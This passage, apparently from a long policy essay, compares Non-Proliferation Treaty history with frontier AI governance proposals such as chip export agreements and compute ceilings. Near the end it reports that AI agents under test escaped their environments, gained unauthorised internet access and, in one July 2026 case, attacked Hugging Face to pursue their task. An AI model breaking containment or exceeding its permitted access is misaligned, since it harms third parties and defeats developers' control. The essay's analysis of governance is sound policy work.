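| Followers of Waltz | Do without it in some regions | A slow spread of weapons to states that need them |

Most of these proposals would keep the treaty and add to it. A few scholars suggest that non-nuclear members leave, or threaten to leave, until the nuclear powers disarm. That threat has the same weakness as the one behind the rolling extension, because the states making it would be the first to lose if they carried it out.

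In 1968 a government could accept an unequal treaty for twenty-five years in the hope that the great powers would work out a fairer one in the meantime. That hope is harder to defend now that the treaty has no end date and the great powers have no agreement limiting their weapons. But the case for keeping the treaty never depended entirely on that hope, and none of the alternatives offers Egypt or South Korea a better assurance about its neighbours. A replacement that also bound the nuclear powers would need the consent of Washington and Moscow, as it would have in 1968, and now Beijing's too.

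## What the AI debate can take from the treaty's history

Several current proposals for governing frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, would let a few states or companies keep developing it and restrict everyone else. A handful of companies train these systems on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the amount of calculation involved is called "compute".

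*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several adapt the idea of controlling a scarce ingredient, with advanced chips in place of plutonium and enriched uranium. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between its members and everyone else, which is similar to India's complaint in 1967.

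### Who would restrict whom

Belfield (2024) makes the proposal closest to the treaty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a new international agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and only certified states could import the most advanced chips. The rules would require companies to tell their government about large training runs, protect their systems from theft and share the results of safety tests. He also proposes a joint project by the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier systems.

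Belfield fears that without such arrangements, training runs could be secret or insecure, and AI could help malicious people make cyber-weapons or even biological weapons. He thinks huge projects run by technology companies alone or by single states would be less legitimate than the joint project and easier to misuse.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI systems able to do the work of skilled hackers and virologists could spread widely and make it easier for "rogue actors" to cause a catastrophe. It proposes keeping dangerous AI from such people while the United States strengthens its own position. Hatz also describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out.

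The US government may already have restricted exports of AI systems as well as chips. The OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that the government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two systems made by the American company Anthropic. This is weak evidence because it comes from a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) discusses a rule that would also restrict the leading countries. The NATO countries and China would agree on a ceiling for the compute anyone could use to train an AI system. Finke compares this with unrestricted development, which he considers a danger to all of humanity, including people in countries that build no AI.

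### The old comparisons in their new form

Hendrycks and his colleagues make Aiken's argument that a dangerous technology will spread to people with less to lose. Their abstract, like Aiken's speeches, contains no figures. Belfield does give figures, but they are reasons to expect only a small number of developers. He thinks the largest training run by 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, a leading system of 2023. Its data centre would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

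McNamara expected more countries to build a bomb because he expected its price to fall. Belfield expects the price of reaching the AI frontier to rise, which would keep almost everyone away from it even without an agreement. On his assumptions, the danger comes from theft or from a reckless project by one of the few who can pay. Older systems could also be dangerous once they are cheap to copy or reproduce.

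Finke's ceiling resembles the cut-off that India and Sweden wanted. Both would leave in place what already exists. The ceiling would not stop progress, because developers could still improve their data and methods.

In the 1960s the demand for restraint came mainly from countries without nuclear weapons, but in AI it also comes from inside the industry. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, notes that the head of Anthropic has urged his rivals to slow down together so that regulators can catch up. Kluth says they might not, because each side has to assume that the other could cheat. President Trump believes that the United States is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while China cannot slow down without accepting second place. The Soviet government may have avoided a missile freeze in 1967 for the same reason.

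Distrust of this kind also delayed a comprehensive test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with the dispute over that ban.

Belfield's joint project is the AI counterpart of sharing nuclear weapons within an alliance, and could give American allies a part in developing frontier AI. But the Multilateral Force failed partly because the Soviet Union regarded it as proliferation, and China could see an American-led AI project the same way. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the last of the project's five phases, after the allies have merged the remaining projects into their own. The history of the Multilateral Force suggests talking to the adversary earlier, because Washington spent years promising its allies a shared nuclear fleet that it later gave up to get a treaty.

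The AI debate has a weaker version of the view that wide access does little harm. Some developers release "open-weight" systems, publishing the numbers produced by training so that anyone can download, run and alter the system. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) sees benefits in this openness but accepts that nobody can contain a system after its release. Waltz made a much stronger claim, that more nuclear states could be safe because a government that used the bomb would expect to lose its own cities. A criminal with a downloaded AI system has no cities to lose, and the victims may never find out who attacked them. Anyone arguing for open release therefore has to show that its benefits outweigh the misuse, or that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

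### Questions to put to an unequal rule

People came to treat Kennedy's warning as a firm forecast and credited the treaty with preventing every nuclear state that did not appear. Supporters of a rule restricting AI can avoid this by making a prediction that others can check, stating how many groups will have systems capable of a specific harm by a given date without the rule. If those groups have not appeared by then, the supporters should have to explain why the rule is still necessary.

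A forecast's accuracy also depends on whether it counts those who could build something or those who would. Most of the countries in McNamara's table, including Canada, had little desire for a bomb and never built one. But a forecast based on capability alone may be fairly accurate about how many companies will build frontier AI systems, because a company that can build one usually has customers for it.

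The correction works much better for misuse, since few people want to cause a catastrophe. But a technology with many users can be dangerous even if hardly any of them are malicious. If a system has 100 million users and one in ten million would use it for a serious attack, there are ten attackers, while the same proportion of the world's states would round to zero.

A third lesson is that a demand called "unrealistic" may be one that a government has chosen to refuse. Some of the demands that failed in 1967 and 1968, such as inspection inside the Soviet Union, were close to impossible, but Washington rejected others by choice. Anyone who says that the leading AI states or companies cannot accept a limit should explain who refuses and why.

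A vague promise can lead to a long dispute, as Article VI's did. A deadline seems to help, since governments met the one they set in 1995 for finishing a test ban treaty, but that treaty has not entered into force. Promises made by those with privileges therefore need a measure of progress, a deadline, someone else to judge whether they have been kept, and a penalty if they have not.

### The chips agreement as an example

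Belfield built his agreement on the American export controls that existed in September 2024, so an importing state can compare it with those controls as well as with free trade in chips. The state would lose something relative to free trade, but it might be better off than under the controls alone, because it could qualify under a published standard instead of depending on decisions in Washington. Supporters who say the agreement would benefit importers are presumably comparing it with the controls, and they should say so.

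Belfield also pointed to an American executive order that required extra scrutiny of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield thus assumed a level of domestic regulation that the federal government soon abandoned. An agency would now have more trouble certifying the United States, which has the most to lose from being refused certification.

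Chips measure capability, like the resources that American estimators graded in 1961. A certificate would show that a state regulates its companies, but not what its government wants to do with AI. States with no secret projects would be the most willing to let inspectors in. If the members then behaved well, the agreement would look more effective than it was, because of the same selection effect that exaggerates the treaty's success.

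A government that wanted a secret military project would have reason to stay out of the agreement and smuggle chips or make its own. The agreement could still slow the project and make it more expensive. Belfield has good evidence for this. He finds that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. No country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections, so it would be wrong to dismiss a similar system just because the most determined governments might avoid it.

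The obvious alternative is to limit everyone's compute, including that of the United States and China. Kluth's account suggests that these two governments are now the obstacle to such a limit, as Washington and Moscow once were to a cut-off. Belfield's agreement would put more pressure on importers than on the countries that control the supply of chips. For example, a threat to withhold chips from the United States would not be very convincing if the United States had to carry it out.

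According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival will not find an AI proposal fair if it locks in another country's lead. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But mutual vulnerability was not enough. Both sides had long been able to destroy each other's cities when they were still arguing about the NATO fleet, and they agreed on the main articles only after the United States had given up the fleet.

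Belfield's proposed agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as check compliance. This resembles the treaty's promise of civil nuclear technology, but it would need to be more specific. The exporting states could promise certified members a stated share of each year's advanced chips, and agree that inspectors would enter American data centres on the same terms and from the same day as those in other countries. An independent auditor could publish the results every year.

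The penalty for breaking such a promise is harder to design. If the importers responded by expelling the inspectors, they would lose the assurance about their neighbours that they had joined for. They could instead close their markets to companies from the state that had broken its promises. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that AI companies depend on spreading their products quickly and widely. Brazil and Egypt had no similar option in 1968, because the nuclear powers were not trying to sell them nuclear weapons.

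Finke surveyed earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends restricting AI development for a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify when development could safely continue. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He gives most weight to whether a condition for ending the restrictions accurately reflects the danger, then to national sovereignty, and then to whether anyone can verify that a state has met the condition.

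The dispute over Article VI is a reason to give verification a higher priority, at least for promises made by the leaders. A condition that accurately captures the danger is little use if each government can decide for itself whether it has been met. Finke would reply that an easily checked condition may measure the wrong thing, and that companies would work to satisfy it without making AI any safer. Negotiators could address both concerns by using a simple test of whether the leaders have kept their promises and leaving the harder judgement about safety to experts.

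A fixed term would also work differently for the two proposals. If the chips agreement expired, the states it had kept from buying chips would gain, so its supporters would have to offer them something in return for renewing it. If a ceiling for everyone expired, the leading developers would gain most, so they would have a reason to let it lapse. Finke notes that they could spend the last years of the term preparing to expand.

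### No AI counterpart to the first explosion

The treaty separates nuclear from non-nuclear states by whether they have set off a nuclear explosion. There were unclear cases below that line, such as Israel, but a state has either set off a nuclear explosion or not, and other countries can usually detect one.

AI systems improve gradually and in several skills at once. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has no equivalent of the uranium enrichment level, which helps inspectors tell a peaceful programme from a dangerous one. The same system may help a laboratory design a medicine and a terrorist work on a pathogen. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, though compute comes nearest.

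Governments have used compute as a substitute for a clear threshold, but developers learn to do more with less of it. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A system that needs 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, twice the usual threshold, would need only an eighth of the threshold after four years. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more and more developers. Belfield wants to raise it over time so that it covers only the frontier, but it would then stop covering abilities once thought dangerous enough to regulate. He admits that large improvements in methods would weaken the case for his proposals.

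This difference also affects what a country loses by staying out. Sweden could give up the bomb and remain a rich industrial country. A country without frontier AI might fall behind in medicine, industry and defence all at once. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* likewise argues that advanced AI is better compared with earlier information technologies than with the bomb. If they are right, the countries leading in AI would have to offer much more than the treaty did to get other states to accept a lower status.

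### How long an exclusive right might last

The treaty's distinction between five nuclear-weapon states and the rest has lasted for more than half a century, but a similar distinction in AI could become obsolete before a treaty establishing it was ratified. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, which companies let people use without publishing the underlying numbers.

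| Stage in the treaty's history | Length | Number of four-month lags |
|---|---|---|
| From identical drafts to the General Assembly's approval, 1967–68 | Over 9 months | More than 2 |
| From the first American draft to signature, 1965–68 | Over 34 months | Almost 9 |
| From the Irish Resolution to entry into force, 1961–70 | 99 months | Almost 25 |
| Initial term | 300 months | 75 |

If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed systems about four months from now. Diplomats working at the pace of 1967 would still be discussing the text of a treaty by then. A rule that made licensed companies wait six months before releasing a new system would achieve little if an unlicensed developer could publish an equally good one in the meantime.

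Restrictions can still be useful even if the lag is only four months. The leaders would still have the best systems, since they would keep improving while others caught up. The four-month estimate also assumes there is no strict agreement on chips, and such an agreement might lengthen the lag. Even someone with a free copy of a system needs many chips to run it on a large scale. But a government that justifies an exclusive right by the danger of a particular ability has to consider how soon that ability will be available to everyone.

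The lag between countries is not much longer. Finke assumes American systems are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He proposes that a state give four months' notice before leaving his agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but a country starting from nothing would have needed years to build a bomb.

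### The case against the nuclear analogy

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that nuclear history is a poor template for governing AI. Minval published it in Russian, and Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* summarised it in Romanian. The essay notes that the comparison has become popular. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI.

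Its first objection is that the comparison makes the nuclear order look more successful than it was. The essay attributes much of the restraint to American pressure, cost and domestic politics, as when Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. It adds that the treaty could hardly stop governments determined to get the bomb and able to withstand pressure. It also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons went up to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

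Most of this agrees with the evidence that the treaty by itself prevented only a few new arsenals. But the essay goes too far when it credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi programme. The 1981 strike destroyed a reactor, and Iraq kept working secretly towards a bomb. The essay also treats superpower pressure and the treaty as separate causes, although the two worked together in South Korea.

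The essay's second objection is that AI is harder to govern. Inspectors can track nuclear material far better than they can track the components of AI. Governments built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies build most AI, for profit, and move faster than regulators. AI also has uses in almost every part of the economy.

The third objection is political: AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that advanced systems left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to the essay, these incidents are unlikely to create lasting public pressure because they have not yet caused large-scale harm, but waiting for a disaster would be too dangerous.

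The treaty's history makes this last objection somewhat less discouraging. Governments signed the treaty 23 years after Hiroshima, and in the 1960s Washington was responding to China's test and the prospect of others, so officials acted partly on a forecast. But they had all seen photographs of Hiroshima, so nobody had to persuade them that a nuclear explosion would be terrible, only that more countries might be able to cause one. People who want to restrict AI have to persuade officials both that it is dangerous and that the danger could spread.

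Hatz has a good answer to critics who reject the analogy altogether. A comparison can be useful for the differences it reveals, and a nuclear policy that would fail for AI still provides a warning. This applies especially to arguments for unequal rules, which can contain the same mistakes even though chips are very different from plutonium.

### Governments that do not own what they would promise to control

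The five nuclear powers could promise not to transfer their weapons because they owned them. If the American government made a similar promise about AI, it would be doing so on behalf of companies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* argues that the heads of these companies make decisions that could affect millions of people without any democratic mandate, and that only oversight covering all of them would be adequate.

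The companies have also had trouble controlling their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that can carry out long tasks without supervision. The agents broke out of their closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. The case for reserving frontier AI for a few developers depends on those developers being the safe ones. The incident fits Trivedi's view of where the danger lay better than Winkler's, because the agents belonged to a leading developer and not a newcomer.

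The incident strengthens the case for inspecting the leaders first, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty never required. It doesn't show that newcomers would do better, since a company with less money and experience might have lost control sooner and told nobody.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. Belfield also starts with domestic regulation and would add the agency and the chips agreement later. Neither view requires governments to postpone all international talks. In 1966, once the American and Soviet governments had resolved their main political dispute, they could settle the treaty's first two articles in about a week because each controlled its own weapons. A government that cannot yet tell a company to stop a training run has less to offer in such a negotiation.
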